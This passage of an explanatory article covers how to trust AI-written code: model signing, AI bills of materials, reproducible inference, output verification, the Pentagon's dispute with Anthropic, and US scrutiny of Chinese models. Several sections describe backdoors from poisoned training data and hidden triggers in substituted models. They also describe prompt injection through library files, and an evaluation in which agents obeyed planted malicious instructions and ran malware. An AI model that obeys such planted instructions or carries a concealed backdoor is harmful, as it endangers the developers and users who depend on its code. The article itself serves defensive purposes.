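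But size doesn't prevent a breach. SolarWinds had a security staff and signed its updates, but it still sent a backdoor to thousands of customers. Governments can also put pressure on a supplier they can regulate, and a large AI company is a more obvious target for that than the author of a date library.

The market may also have fewer independent suppliers than it appears to. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models. If the accusation is right, a programmer who uses one of these companies' models to check an American model's code may get a less independent opinion than they would expect from a separate company.

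### What evidence of origin can show

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Did a particular party release exactly these files? | Anyone with the weights |
| List of components and training data | What does the supplier say went into the model? | Anyone who receives the list |
| Repeatable inference | Does the same request give the same answer again? | Whoever runs the model |
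| Output verification | Did the declared weights produce this answer? | Anyone with the weights, the full prompt and the random seed |

**Signed files.** The Open Source Security Foundation, OpenSSF, launched version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe. A specification called OpenSSF Model Signing followed in June. It works as follows:

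1. The signer computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings.
2. The signer lists each file and its hash in a manifest.
3. The signer signs the manifest, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an account such as an email address.
4. The user computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks who signed it.

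NVIDIA signs its models this way, and IBM tells users of its Granite models which IBM address to look for. Users need that address because anyone can sign a model under their own name, and a valid signature protects them only if it belongs to the party they meant to trust. Checking the signer lets them detect a counterfeit copy of a well-known model. OpenSSF says signing is worthwhile because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it.

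Signing helps prevent only poisoning that happens after the files are signed, although Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists the poisoning of models and datasets among the attacks it helps prevent. The hash is computed from the final weights and contains no information about how they were trained. If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid. LiteLLM's malicious October release also had a genuine signature.

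An AI bill of materials lists a model's training datasets, the models it builds on and the software it needs. On GitHub, ralphbean distinguishes it from a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of how someone built the model. An accurate bill of materials for Composer 2 would have named Moonshot from the start.

These lists are the supplier's own claims. A signature proves who made them, but users can't tell from the weights whether a dataset is missing. Even a complete and truthful list describes the data in bulk. It might name a collection of billions of web pages, which could include 250 malicious documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The EU's AI Act requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is even less detailed.

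If anyone could repeat inference (running a trained model to get an answer) and get identical code, outsiders could check a provider's work much as they check a reproducible build. But a model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the provider first has to fix the random seed.

That isn't enough, because the rounding differences that affect training also affect inference. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on how many requests there are. This changes the results only slightly, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

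Engineers can force one fixed order, but *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this gives up much of the parallel processing that makes the chips fast. It proposes generating tokens the fast way, then having the same model recheck them in a fixed order. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to that point and continues from the corrected token. This is rare because most tokens match the first time.

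To check which model wrote the code, someone other than the provider has to repeat the run with the declared weights. Repeatability alone isn't enough, because a provider that secretly used a different model could get the same answer from it every time.

**Output verification.** *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check whether a provider ran the declared model, even when the provider's run and the checker's run don't match exactly. Suppose the declared model gives one possible next token a probability of 60% and another 40%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below 0.6. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they draw the same number and should nearly always pick the same token. Rounding can shift the 0.6 boundary slightly in each run, so they disagree only when the number falls between their two boundaries.

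If rounding shifts the boundary by 0.001 on average, they will disagree on about 1 token in 1,000. If the provider has substituted a model that shifts it by 0.05, they will disagree on about 1 in 20. Over 300 tokens, or roughly 30 lines of code, an honest provider would produce 0.3 disagreements on average, and one that substituted the model would produce 15. The sizes of these shifts are assumed, but they show why a short sample can be enough.

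The experiments tested whether the method could detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, which makes the model cheaper to run and can make it less accurate. Within 300 tokens, the method rated a randomly chosen compressed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen uncompressed one more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which also compares some of the model's internal calculations, did as well with only two tokens.

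This kind of check is particularly useful against a provider that swaps in a model with a hidden trigger. Ordinary testers would have to guess the trigger, but the checker reruns the developer's own request on the declared weights. If that request contained the trigger and the trigger changed the code, the rerun will probably produce different code. If the declared weights themselves contain the backdoor, however, both runs will produce the same bad code and the check will pass.

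The checker needs the model's weights, so customers can use the method to check a company that hosts an open model. To check Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies would have to let an outside auditor run the method. The checker also needs the system instructions. An agent may call the model hundreds of times while rewriting one library, and someone would have to save the files and test results included in each call for the check.

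Nobody can run these checks from the finished code alone. A label naming the model in a project's history is worth having, but anyone could have typed it. A team should also save the model's version, the harness's version and the full record of each session. If a supplier later announces that one version of its model was compromised, the team can find the files that version wrote.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

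Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

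In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The government's case is about control. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) writes that the government claims a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

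On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. CCIA, a technology industry association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

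As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The government is right that a developer can restrict how customers use its model, but every developer of a hosted model can do this, so labeling a supplier a risk for that reason alone doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The government's argument is also much stronger for a model that the military uses during operations than for one that writes a library in advance. If Anthropic refused to serve Claude tomorrow, a library that Claude wrote last month would keep working, but a contractor that had planned to have Claude maintain it for Pentagon work would need another model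 or a programmer.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so payments are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year.

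In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare Chinese AI models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace, because people can download, adapt and rename them, and that their developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They want an AI bill of materials and an American programme to build competitive open models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure.

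*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the companies' answers also weaken the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

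A company can switch to another model in a day, but the old model's code stays in its programs, and someone would still have to review or rewrite it. Only records of which model wrote which code would show where to look.

The most relevant evidence the report cites for regenerated code is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1. The report's five main findings do not include a backdoor planted in a Chinese model. Much of its other evidence concerns how well the models can attack computers. That is a serious problem, but attackers can download the models whether or not Airbnb uses them.

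American companies can still legally use Chinese models. Before the report came out, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What government evaluations have tested

American and British evaluators have mostly measured what Chinese models can do. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a joint assessment in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on hacking tests, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. By December, AISI found that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

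NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, is older but more relevant to a developer who wants an agent to rewrite a library. It covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Some of the DeepSeek agents downloaded and ran malware in the simulation. An agent reads a library's source and documentation before rewriting it, so an attacker who can edit those files might be able to plant such instructions in them.

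All three DeepSeek models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to misuse. The evaluation measured how easily an outsider could misuse a model that was working as its developer intended. Its key findings don't address whether the developer, or anyone who supplied training data, had planted something in the weights.
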